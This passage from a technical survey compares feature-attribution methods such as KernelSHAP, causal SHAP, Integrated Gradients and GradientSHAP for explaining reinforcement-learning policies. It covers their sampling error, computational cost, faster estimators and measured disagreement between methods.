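Conditional fill-in avoids those states and shows which readings help to predict the action. Qian and colleagues, like Beechey and colleagues, define it using the states that the agent visits under its own policy. The scores therefore describe the agent's habits as well as its network, and two cars with the same braking unit but different driving records would get different scores. Conditional fill-in is also hard to estimate because continuous readings almost never repeat exactly, so the analyst must model how the unknown readings depend on the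 known ones. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for control policies. Marginal fill-in is simple but may break the robot's kinematics, the geometric relations between its joints and limbs. Conditional fill-in respects these relations but is difficult with many readings and requires a lot of computation during training. For the exact version of one kernel-based estimate that the paper discusses, the computation grows with the cube of the number of samples.

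### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP on a policy for a real robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The network received eight readings: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four actions moved the shoulder, elbow and wrist and opened or closed the gripper.

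The joint angles and the two distances contain much of the same information, because the angles determine where the hand is. An analyst using Causal SHAP must specify which features can affect which others. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle. They ran the policy for 15 episodes and explained one moment each of the arm pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. The background data came from the remaining episodes.

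KernelSHAP gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP generally gave more to the joint angles. When the arm pulled the lever, the distances made up more than half of the total size of KernelSHAP's scores for three of the four actions. The causal ordering should produce this difference, because setting a joint angle in causal SHAP also moves the hand, so the angle gets some of the credit that KernelSHAP gives to the distances.

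KernelSHAP and causal SHAP gave the target angle similar scores in all three cases. This is reassuring because the target is independent of the other readings, so causal SHAP should credit it only for its direct effect on the action. When the arm grasped the lever, KernelSHAP gave the lever's current angle much more importance than causal SHAP, which ranked it the least important reading overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious because the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suspect that causal SHAP gave some of the angle's credit to readings earlier in the ordering.

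The study concludes that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition. The results for the joint angles support this, but those for the lever angle do not. The study explains only three moments of one policy and doesn't test which scores better predict the arm's behaviour. The researchers also knew that some assumptions in their causal ordering were doubtful. The ordering includes the target angle because the software required it, even though that angle affects no other reading. It also treats the joints as causes of the gripper opening, which they need not be.

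Causal SHAP seems most useful when physics determines the direction of an effect, such as the effect of a joint angle on the position of a hand. It is less suited to effects that run in both directions over time. A car slows down because an obstacle is near, but its speed also affects how near the obstacle will be a second later, so a single causal ordering can't represent both effects.

IG and GradientSHAP can also evaluate the network on unrealistic states, because both use points on straight lines between states. If a robot is on its back and the baseline is an upright pose, the gravity vector moves from (0, 0, −1) to (0, 0, 1). Halfway along, it is (0, 0, 0), the same impossible reading as in the zero baseline. Baselines close to the state keep the line short and usually reduce this problem.

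### Too few steps

IG has no randomness once the baseline is fixed, but it is inaccurate with too few steps. For the braking unit with the baseline (0, 0), gradients are non-zero only in the last third of the line. Two of five evenly spaced midpoints fall in that third, so the scores are (0.4, 0.2), which sum to 0.6 instead of 0.5.

With 50 midpoints, 17 lie in the last third, so the scores are (0.34, 0.17), which sum to 0.51. More steps don't always improve the estimate. Three midpoints happen to give exactly the right scores, while ten give a total of 0.45. For a single threshold like this one, the error in the average gradient is at most 1/(2m) with m midpoints, so doubling the number of steps halves the worst-case error. Captum's more sophisticated default rule loses much of its advantage here because it is designed for smooth functions, and a ReLU's gradient jumps.

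Yu and colleagues used 25 steps, taking the gradient at the end of each. The same rule would give the braking unit scores of (0.36, 0.18), which add up to 8% too much. An error of this size would not matter much for a broad ranking of nine kinds of sensor. However, they also added up the absolute values of the scores over the actions, and completeness does not apply to such totals. It can only be checked on the signed scores for each action, before this step.

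The *completeness gap* is the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. A large gap means that IG needs more steps, but a small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, for the function max(0, x − 0.65) + max(0, y − 0.55), with the state (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the correct IG scores are (0.35, 0.45). Approximating IG with five midpoints gives (0.4, 0.4), which has the correct total of 0.8 but makes the features look equally important. A better test is to double the number of steps until the individual scores stop changing.

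### Too few draws

GradientSHAP adds randomness, because each draw picks both a baseline and a point on the line. With the two baselines (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), it ranks closeness first in the limit, at (0.267, 0.233). For a single draw, the score for closeness minus the score for speed can take three values:

- −0.1, with probability 1/2, when the draw uses the baseline (0.8, 0.2);
- 0, with probability 1/3, when it uses (0, 0) and a point below the threshold;
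- 0.5, with probability 1/6, when it uses (0, 0) and a point above the threshold.

With Captum's default of five draws, a single 0.5 puts closeness first, because the other four draws can subtract at most 0.4. Speed therefore ranks first when no draw gives 0.5 and at least one gives −0.1. The probability of no 0.5 in five draws is (5/6)⁵ = 0.402, and the probability of five zeros is (1/3)⁵ = 0.004. The difference, 0.398, is the probability that a default run ranks the features in the wrong order.

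The difference averages 0.033 across draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.213. The standard error with n draws is 0.213/√n, so the average difference equals two standard errors when n is (2 × 0.213/0.033)², or about 160. With 50 draws, speed would still come first in about 13% of runs, and with the SHAP library's default of 200, in about 1%. These numbers apply to one small unit with two background states. A policy with dozens of readings may need fewer draws to identify its most important feature and many more to separate two features that nearly tie.

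Sturmfels and colleagues also found that, for the same number of samples, GradientSHAP's total converges more slowly than IG's. For the braking unit, the standard error of the total is 0.22 after five draws, almost half of the 0.5 that the scores should add up to. The completeness gap can be misleading here too, because it can be zero when the ranking is wrong. In about 3% of five-draw runs, every draw uses the baseline (0.8, 0.2), which gives scores of (0.2, 0.3) in the wrong order but with the correct total of 0.5.

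Captum can report a separate gap for each GradientSHAP draw. For the braking unit, a draw with the baseline (0, 0) always misses the correct change in output by either 0.5 or 1, even though the method is working as intended. Only the average gap over many draws shows whether the estimate has converged. When there are just a few background states, running IG on each and averaging the results is simpler and removes the randomness.

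### Seeds and error bars

The most direct check on a random method is to rerun it with a different random seed, the number that determines the computer's random draws. Engelhardt and colleagues repeated each KernelSHAP setting five times and reported error bars of one standard deviation. For GradientSHAP, the individual draws from a single run also provide a standard error, if the software keeps them.

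To compare two features, the analyst should put the error bar on the difference between their scores. The same draw often raises or lowers both scores together, so separate error bars exaggerate the uncertainty in the difference. For the braking unit, an analyst who treated the two scores as independent would estimate that separating them takes about 530 draws, more than three times the number actually needed. A short trial run can give a rough estimate of how many draws the full run will need.

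Repeated runs should also use a new random selection of background data if the original selection was random. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did this for a deep network trained on hospital records. Both the SHAP values and the variable rankings changed between selections, though less when the selections were larger. The most and least important variables kept their ranks better than those in between, so a list of the top three variables is probably more reliable than the order of the tenth and eleventh.

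Averaging over an episode removes only part of this noise, because summaries usually average absolute scores, and noise makes an absolute score larger when the true score is close to zero. If a feature's true score is zero at every step and the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, its average absolute score over a long episode will be about 0.08. Reducing that average requires more draws at each step.

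## Why is KernelSHAP expensive on large inputs, and what makes it cheaper?

Extra draws take little computation for GradientSHAP, whereas KernelSHAP has to run the network on every background state for each coalition it draws. The total is manageable for a robot with eight readings, but it reaches millions of network passes per decision for an agent that plays from the screen. Several methods reduce this computation, though some also change what the scores mean.

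### How the cost adds up

The number of forward passes is

passes = coalitions × background states × explained states

followed by a regression for each explained state and output. One forward pass returns all of a network's outputs, so the same passes serve all eight of Ant's torques, whereas a gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each torque.

An exact calculation for version 4 of Ant would have to evaluate all of its roughly 134 million coalitions, which takes 13.4 billion passes per state with 100 background states. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. By default, the SHAP library uses 2M + 2,048 coalitions, which is 2,102 for Ant, or about one in 64,000.

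The table shows the cost of explaining one state with 100 background states.

| Input | Features | All coalitions | Default coalitions | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 256 | all | about 25,600 |
| Hopper | 11 | 2,048 | all | about 205,000 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 131,072 | 2,082 | 208,200 |
| Ant, version 4 | 27 | 134 million | 2,102 | 210,200 |
| Ant, version 5 | 105 | 4 × 10³¹ | 2,258 | 225,800 |
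| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ | 58,496 | 5,849,600 |

KernelSHAP takes about as much computation on version 5 of Ant as on Hopper, because most of its default sample size is a constant 2,048. That sample covers every coalition of features for Hopper but almost none for Ant, so accuracy can differ greatly even when run times are similar.

The last row is a typical Atari agent, which receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels. If the network processes 10,000 of these inputs per second, KernelSHAP would take almost ten minutes to explain one decision. Saliency needs one backward pass for the same decision, and IG needs about 50.

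The regression also becomes slow, because its running time grows with the number of coalitions times the square of the number of features (Musco and Witter, 2024, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*). For the Atari agent, that product is about 47 trillion. Storing all the filled-in inputs at once would take about 165 gigabytes, even at one byte per pixel. Graphics processors shorten the wait but don't reduce the number of passes. The KernelSHAP version in RAPIDS, a library for these processors, has the same default number of coalitions.

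### Too few coalitions

Each coalition gives the regression one equation, in which the scores of the known features should sum to the change in output that they produce together. With too few equations, many sets of scores fit equally well.

Suppose three features have scores that must sum to 0.6, and the only coalition drawn contains just the first feature, which raises the output by 0.3. The first score is then 0.3, but the other two could be any pair that sums to 0.3, such as 0.3 and 0 or 1 and −0.7. Musco and Witter choose the smallest scores that fit, which gives 0.15 to each. The two features then look equally important only because no drawn coalition contained one without the other.

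Adding the opposite coalition, with only the second and third features known, doesn't separate their scores either. Since the total is fixed, a coalition and its complement give the same sum. The SHAP library draws coalitions in such pairs. For the Atari agent, its default of 58,496 coalitions makes 29,248 pairs, so there are barely more independent equations than the 28,223 unknown scores left after applying completeness. If the user also keeps the default of ten top features, at most ten of the 28,224 pixels get a non-zero score.

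Even with enough equations, the scores can be noisy because interactions make the equations conflict, so the best fit depends on which coalitions are sampled. If the network were additive between the state and the background, any M − 1 independent equations would give the exact scores. Musco and Witter measure this conflict by how poorly the best linear fit matches the coalition values. In their tests, errors grew with this mismatch for every regression-based estimator. A policy with many thresholds like the braking unit's may therefore need more coalitions than a smoother policy with the same number of readings.

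Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the noise in KernelSHAP's estimates by explaining one income prediction 250 times. Nearly all the error came from variance between runs rather than consistent bias, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many coalitions.

They turned this into a stopping rule. The program makes several independent estimates from small batches of coalitions and uses their variance to estimate the variance for the full sample. It stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 500 coalitions, reaching 1% should take about 12,500 in total. These standard deviations reflect only the choice of coalitions, so a different set of background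 states could still change the scores by more than they suggest.

### How many background states does a policy need?

Engelhardt and colleagues tested this on six control tasks: Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines, and five simulated robots. They reduced each agent's recorded states to 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 1,000 background states, using either random sampling or k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the centre of each group. Lunar Lander had only about 1,700 recorded states before this reduction.

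With each background set, they explained the same 1,000 states from separate episodes. They divided the SHAP scores for each action dimension by that action's standard deviation, so that large and small actions counted equally. They measured error as the root mean squared difference from the scores obtained with 1,000 background states. The results varied little between the five runs of each setting.

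The error fell roughly as a power of the number of background states. An exponent of 0.5 in the table means that using four times as many states halves the error. The last two columns give the error that the fitted formulas predict for five background states, as a fraction of the action's standard deviation.

| Task | Readings | Action dimensions | Exponent, sampled | Exponent, clustered | Error at five states, sampled | Error at five states, clustered |
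|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

For sampled states, the exponents are close to 0.5, as expected when averaging independent draws. Clustering gave smaller errors because the centres represent the visited states better than a random sample does. However, its exponent falls from 0.83 or more with eight readings to 0.43 with 27. For Ant, clustering roughly halves the error at a given size, but adding states reduces the error no faster than it does with sampling. Six tasks are too few to establish a trend, but there is little reason to expect clustering to do better still on inputs with thousands of pixels.

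Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that about five background states are enough, because with five or more the errors were well below their threshold, the standard deviation of the SHAP scores. That threshold is reasonable for seeing the broad pattern of the scores, but too lenient for ranking features that have nearly equal scores. According to the fitted formulas, reducing the error for Lunar Lander to 0.05 would take about 18 clustered states or 86 sampled ones.

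Explaining 1,000 states took minutes for Lunar Lander and Swimmer, up to about an hour for Hopper, and roughly one to six hours for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Clustering added at most a few minutes. For the three larger robots, the times rose only a few-fold when the number of background states rose a thousandfold, so much of the time must have been spent on something other than network passes.

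The library's defaults are a possible explanation. According to SHAP's documentation, the older default ran an extra feature-selection step when the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions. With default settings, this step would have applied to the three larger robots but not to the other three tasks. If the step ran, reducing the background data would save less time than the formula for the number of passes suggests.

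The reference scores also came from KernelSHAP, so the experiment tests whether small background sets agree with a large one, but can't show that the large one is right. For Lunar Lander, Swimmer and Hopper, the default settings would have covered every coalition, so the only sampling error would come from the background data. For the other three, both the reference and the test runs would also contain noise from sampling coalitions. All the runs used marginal fill-in, so any distortion from impossible combinations of joint angles and speeds would affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel.

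### Better ways to draw coalitions

The simplest improvement is *paired sampling*, which Covert and Lee proposed. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also uses its complement, in which the known and unknown features swap places.

To see why this helps, let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not. An interaction between two features adds something to the coalition value only when both are known, so it contributes in proportion to zᵢzⱼ. Subtracting the complement's value leaves

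zᵢzⱼ − (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ) = zᵢ + zⱼ − 1

which is linear, so the regression can fit it exactly. If the features interact only in twos, the scores are exact as soon as there are enough independent pairs. Interactions among three or more features still cause noise.

For the braking unit, one pair is enough, which is why the fit to closeness alone and speed alone gave the exact Shapley values.

Covert and Lee compared the number of coalitions needed to reach a given accuracy on four datasets, explaining 100 predictions from each. Paired sampling needed about nine times fewer on average. The reduction ranged from 2.5 times for a cancer dataset with 100 genes to almost 14 times for a credit dataset. They could not prove that pairing helps standard KernelSHAP, as opposed to an unbiased variant they also studied, but *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that it does. The SHAP library already includes paired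 sampling.

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes which coalitions the program draws. It samples them in proportion to their *leverage scores*, which measure how much each coalition's row of data can influence the regression. These scores are equal for all coalitions of the same size and add up to the same total for every size, so the program picks a size from 1 to M − 1 with equal probability and then picks a random coalition of that size. For an Ant with 27 readings, 8% of the draws contain either one reading or 26, compared with about 27% under KernelSHAP's weights. The program then reweights the equations so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values.

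In theory, the number of coalitions that Leverage SHAP needs for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. On eight datasets from the SHAP library, it had about 50% lower squared error on average than the library's KernelSHAP. With ten coalitions per feature, the mean squared error, relative to the size of the true scores, fell from 0.0104 to 0.0042 on the Adult dataset and from 0.0231 to 0.0139 on Communities. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, KernelSHAP would need about twice as many coalitions to halve its error. The tests used tree-based models, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute, so the gain for a deep policy may differ.

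Neither change alters the quantity that KernelSHAP estimates. Nor does the method in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), which never draws the same coalition twice. The method was about as accurate as an improved KernelSHAP in the R package shapr, and its main advantage is a new way to calculate error bars.

Other recent methods replace the linear fit with a more flexible one. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between features to the regression and reports more accurate scores than KernelSHAP. It still converges to the exact Shapley values as the sample approaches all 2ᴹ coalitions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that some methods lack this property. They fit a simpler model, such as a set of decision trees, to the network's coalition values and return that model's Shapley values. If the simpler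 model can't represent the network, the scores may remain wrong no matter how many coalitions the program evaluates. An analyst who uses such a method on a policy should therefore check how well the simpler model predicts coalition values it was not fitted to.

Using less background data per coalition can also reduce the computation. For two methods that explain a model over a whole dataset, Covert and Lee combined each coalition with a single random data point instead of averaging over many, which made both methods much faster. If KernelSHAP did the same with background states, explaining one of the Atari agent's decisions would take about 58,500 passes instead of 5.8 million. Each equation would be noisier, however, so KernelSHAP would probably need more coalitions.

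Even with these sampling methods, determining scores for M features takes at least M − 1 coalitions, unless the method assumes something about the scores, such as that most are zero. For the Atari agent, that means at least 28,223 coalitions, about half the default. Using far fewer requires reducing the number of features.

### Grouping pixels into regions

Pixels are easy to group. Dividing the 84 × 84 screen into squares of 12 × 12 pixels, and treating each square as one feature across all four frames, reduces the number of features from 28,224 to 49. KernelSHAP then samples 2,146 coalitions by default, which takes 214,600 passes with 100 background states, about 27 times fewer than before. A 4 × 4 grid has 16 features and only 65,536 possible coalitions, so exact calculation is possible with a small background set. Even tests of new estimators use about this many features. For example,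 the image classifiers in *ShapleyOG* (2026) have 14 or 16 each.

Even when inputs are grouped, the sample can be too small. By default, the OpenXAI Project's *KernelShap* divides an image into segments but draws only 25 coalitions. Together with completeness, 25 coalitions can determine at most 26 scores. If an image has more segments than that, its scores depend partly on how the software chooses among equally good fits.

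Grouping pixels into squares also changes what the scores measure. A square's score measures how the output changes when all its pixels become known together, which generally differs from the sum of the pixels' own Shapley values. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if three pixels are all lit and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is a black screen. When all three are lit, each pixel gets one third, so the first two have a combined score of two thirds. If the analyst groups those two into one feature, the group and the third pixel each get one half.

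Unlike SHAP, IG always gives a group a score equal to the sum of its pixels' scores, because the pixels move along the same straight line whether or not the analyst groups them. IG and SHAP can therefore agree on individual pixels and disagree on regions, even though the network hasn't changed.

The best groups depend on what the analyst wants to know. Combining the same square across four frames shows which part of the screen mattered, but it can't separate a ball's position from its movement, which the agent can only detect by comparing frames. Separate groups for each frame would help with this, but there would be four times as many features. Grouping by object gives more readable scores, such as one for the ball and one for the paddle, but the analyst then has to find the objects and decide what the screen should look like without them.

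### Explaining learned features

Qian and colleagues reduced the number of features in another way. In ReShap, a convolutional network compresses the four frames into 16 numbers, and SHAP attributes the agent's choice to those numbers. With 16 features, the default is only 2,080 coalitions.

The scores no longer refer to anything on the screen. They apply to learned features that have no labels, so a high score for feature 13 doesn't show whether the agent reacted to a ghost or a pellet. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and list giving the features a meaning as future work. The scores also don't explain the first part of the network, which compresses the input. An analyst could apply saliency or IG to trace feature 13 back to the pixels, but this would add another method with its own baseline and errors.

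ReShap also trains simple models to imitate the agent from the 16 features, using states from 1,000 episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of these models, a decision tree, almost exactly matched the returns of the PPO and DQN agents. In RoadRunner, the trees earned 102.7% of the PPO agent's return and 98.9% of the DQN agent's. This suggests that the compressed features retain most of what those agents need. It doesn't show that the SHAP scores are right, because the simple models learn from the agent's actions without using the scores.

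The results are more mixed for Lunar Lander, where the features are physical readings. A decision tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression chose the same action in 73% of states but earned 198.4% of the agent's return. A model that usually chooses the same action as the agent can therefore still perform much worse or much better at the task.

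### Training a network to produce the scores

KernelSHAP fits a new regression for every state. FastSHAP, a method for supervised learning, trains a second network to estimate all of an input's Shapley values in one forward pass. During training, it draws random inputs and coalitions and penalises the network when the scores of a coalition's features do not sum to the change in output that those features produce. This is KernelSHAP's regression fitted across the whole dataset. FastSHAP then adds the same amount to every score to make the total correct, so, as with KernelSHAP, completeness is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

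*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* adapts this to policies under the name FastSVERL. To explain the probability of an action, it first trains a network to estimate coalition values. This network receives a state with some features replaced by a marker value and is trained to predict the probability that the policy gives the action in the full state. Many states may share the known features, so the best prediction is the average probability across those states, which is the coalition value with conditional fill-in. A second network then learns the Shapley values from these estimates. FastSVERL can also explain the expected return, using a further network to estimate the return when the agent lacks some features in one state.

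The main accuracy test used a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, for which exact values are available. Over 20 runs, all three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, or a typical error below 0.1. Each network was less accurate when trained on another network's estimates than when trained on exact values.

Larger versions of the game had 24, 30 and 36 features, and the largest had at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the coalition values and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the Shapley values, with no clear increase from the smallest of these games to the largest. These results are promising for computation but give little evidence of accuracy, because exact values were infeasible to compute and the final error only measures how well the second network fitted the first one's estimates. In a separate grid-world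 test, the amount of training needed rose with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features.

The first network was unnecessary for explaining behaviour. In the small Mastermind game, FastSVERL could replace each estimated coalition value with the policy's output in one random visited state that matched the known features. A single output is very noisy, but the noise averages out over training. Skipping the first network halved total training time, and the resulting scores were as accurate as those learned from exact coalition values.

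A trained explainer can also be updated alongside an agent that is still learning. When the policy improved quickly, the explainer's errors rose sharply with one or two explainer updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. KernelSHAP would have to recompute every explanation after each change to the policy.

Training FastSVERL saves compute only if there are many decisions to explain. For the 36-feature game, KernelSHAP with 100 background states would need 212,000 forward passes per decision. If each of FastSVERL's 1.9 million updates took as much compute as 300 forward passes, training would take about as much as explaining 2,700 decisions with KernelSHAP. After training, each new explanation would take almost no compute.

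FastSVERL uses conditional fill-in, which can reverse the sign of a score when readings are correlated, so its scores are not just KernelSHAP's computed faster. It also needs a good sample of the states the agent visits. The study identifies this as a key difficulty for continuous readings, since a record of past states covers only a small part of what a robot with many joints might encounter.

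## How much do the methods disagree on trained networks in general?

The worked examples prove that the methods can disagree, but they don't show how much they disagree on networks trained on real data. Researchers have measured this mostly on classifiers of records, text and images. The amount of disagreement they found depends on which methods they compared, the type of data, and what they counted as agreement.

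### What counts as agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two methods disagreed if they chose different top features, ordered them differently or gave them different signs. All but one thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. That is true of saliency and SHAP, but IG and SHAP scores are both in the units of the output, so their sizes can be compared if both methods explain the same output against the same baseline.

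The researchers turned these answers into six measures. To see how the measures differ, suppose two methods each score how much five of a robot's readings influence one torque.

| Reading | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Speed | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hip angle | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Height | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tilt | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Four of the measures look only at each method's top k features, ranked by absolute score. Here k is 3.

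- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k that the methods have in common. Both choose the knee angle, speed and hip angle, so it is 1.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings. Only the knee angle does, so it is 1/3.
- *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign. The knee and hip angles do, so it is 2/3.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign, which gives 1/3.

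The other two measures compare how the methods rank all the features, or any subset the user selects. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's) runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and is 0.9 here. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. It is also 0.9, because only speed and hip angle swap places. Some studies instead use Kendall's tau, which rescales this share to run from −1 to 1 and gives 0.8.

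A paper could therefore describe these two attributions as agreeing perfectly or as agreeing on one feature in three. Two methods that ranked seven features at random would share 71% of their top five features on average, and never less than 60%, but their rank agreement would average only 14%.

Measures that use the whole ranking have a different weakness, because they give unimportant features as much weight as important ones. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found an average Kendall's tau of only 0.01 between methods on one sentence from a film review, although their heatmaps looked much alike. If two methods ranked the five most important words in a 30-word sentence identically but ordered the other 25 at random, tau would average only 0.31. This is because 300 of the 435 word pairs that tau compares would come from those 25 words.

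### Records, text and images

Krishna and colleagues used four datasets and six methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, IG, KernelSHAP and LIME. Two of the datasets were tables. One had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, with risk labels from the commercial program COMPAS, and the other had 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

On the defendants' data, gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, and plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but both of the latter disagreed strongly with both of the former. This split is expected from the formulas, and it held for every measure and for both logistic regression and a neural network. The results for the loan applicants were broadly similar. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same split in networks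 trained on brain scans. Correlations between IG and gradient × input were at least 0.96, while the correlation between saliency and IG was −0.35 in one case.

Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants when explaining the neural network. Sampling error can't explain much of the disagreement on these data, because Krishna and colleagues evaluated all 128 coalitions for KernelSHAP and used 1,500 steps for IG.

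The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because 20 features can be ordered in more ways than seven. Part of the drop in agreement comes from the measure itself, since the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression, which fits the algebra.

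For text, the model was a recurrent network that predicted the topic of a news sentence, and the features were the sentence's words. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1. KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. KernelSHAP used 500 coalitions per sentence, whereas the SHAP library's default for a sentence of average length would be over 2,000. Sampling noise may therefore explain part of the gap, although the researchers had found that larger samples changed the scores little.

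On images, KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90, while IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. This doesn't show that KernelSHAP is more consistent than IG, because KernelSHAP and LIME scored whole regions taken from segmentation maps and were compared only with each other, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. Two maps can also both highlight a dog and still order its pixels in unrelated ways, so a correlation near zero across tens of thousands of pixels doesn't mean that the maps highlight different objects.

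### How people choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of the network trained on the defendants' data. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses.

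When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time. They chose gradient × input in 7% of the disagreements involving it, although its scores were usually close to those of IG, which they chose much more often. Many of their reasons had little to do with the explanations shown. A third concerned a method's theory or publication date, and almost a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two measured faithfulness.

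### Two methods called SHAP

In *Order in the Court*, published a year earlier, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five methods, including GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, on language tasks. They trained a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) and a small transformer (DistilBERT) on five datasets, and explained 500 test examples from each. Two of the tasks were to judge the sentiment of a film review, and three were to compare a pair of sentences. The table shows Kendall's tau for some pairs of methods, averaged over the five datasets.

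| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG and GradientSHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LIME and IG | 0.39 | 0.17 |

For DistilBERT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP ranked only about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each agreed much more closely with the method it extends. Neely and colleagues conclude that the two can't be assumed to be interchangeable, so a paper that reports only "SHAP values" omits an important detail by not naming the method used.

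The tau of 0.48 between IG and GradientSHAP may mostly reflect too few random draws. The researchers used a padding token, which stands for an empty position in the text, as the baseline wherever a method needed one. If that was GradientSHAP's only baseline, it would converge to IG with more draws. The researchers used Captum, where the default is five draws.

The methods agreed more on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT, and more on judging sentiment than on comparing sentences. Neely and colleagues argue that lower agreement doesn't mean the methods are worse on the harder tasks. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no right answer about which word matters more, and several rankings may be equally faithful. Neely and colleagues were responding to papers that judged a new explanation method by its correlation with established ones. They argue that without known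 correct scores, such a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

Medical studies have also produced mixed results. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) found that gradient and perturbation methods partly agreed on networks that detect depression from brain waves, while DeepSHAP's rankings differed from theirs. For a model that detects arousals during sleep, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found a very strong correlation between DeepLIFT's and GradientSHAP's overall rankings of the recording channels. Averaging over many recordings removes much of the disagreement about individual moments, so this correlation doesn't show whether the methods agree about one patient's night.

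### Scores compared with known effects

To find out whether disagreement means that some methods are wrong, Koenen and Wright trained networks on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. They sorted the methods into four groups:

- *prediction-sensitive* methods, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad;
- *fixed-reference* methods, such as gradient × input, whose baseline is implicitly zero;
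- *reference-based* methods, such as IG and DeepLIFT, for which the user chooses a baseline;
- *Shapley-based* methods, such as GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, which average over many baselines.

In one simulation, 12 features had weak, medium or strong effects on the outcome. The researchers trained 200 networks and correlated each method's scores for each feature with that feature's true effects across the test cases. The reference-based and Shapley-based scores followed the true effects closely, especially for stronger ones. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones. The correlations for plain gradients were scattered around zero for continuous features.

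The test's design partly explains the poor result for gradients. An accurate gradient of a linear effect is constant, so it can't correlate with anything. The result therefore doesn't show that gradients measure sensitivity badly.

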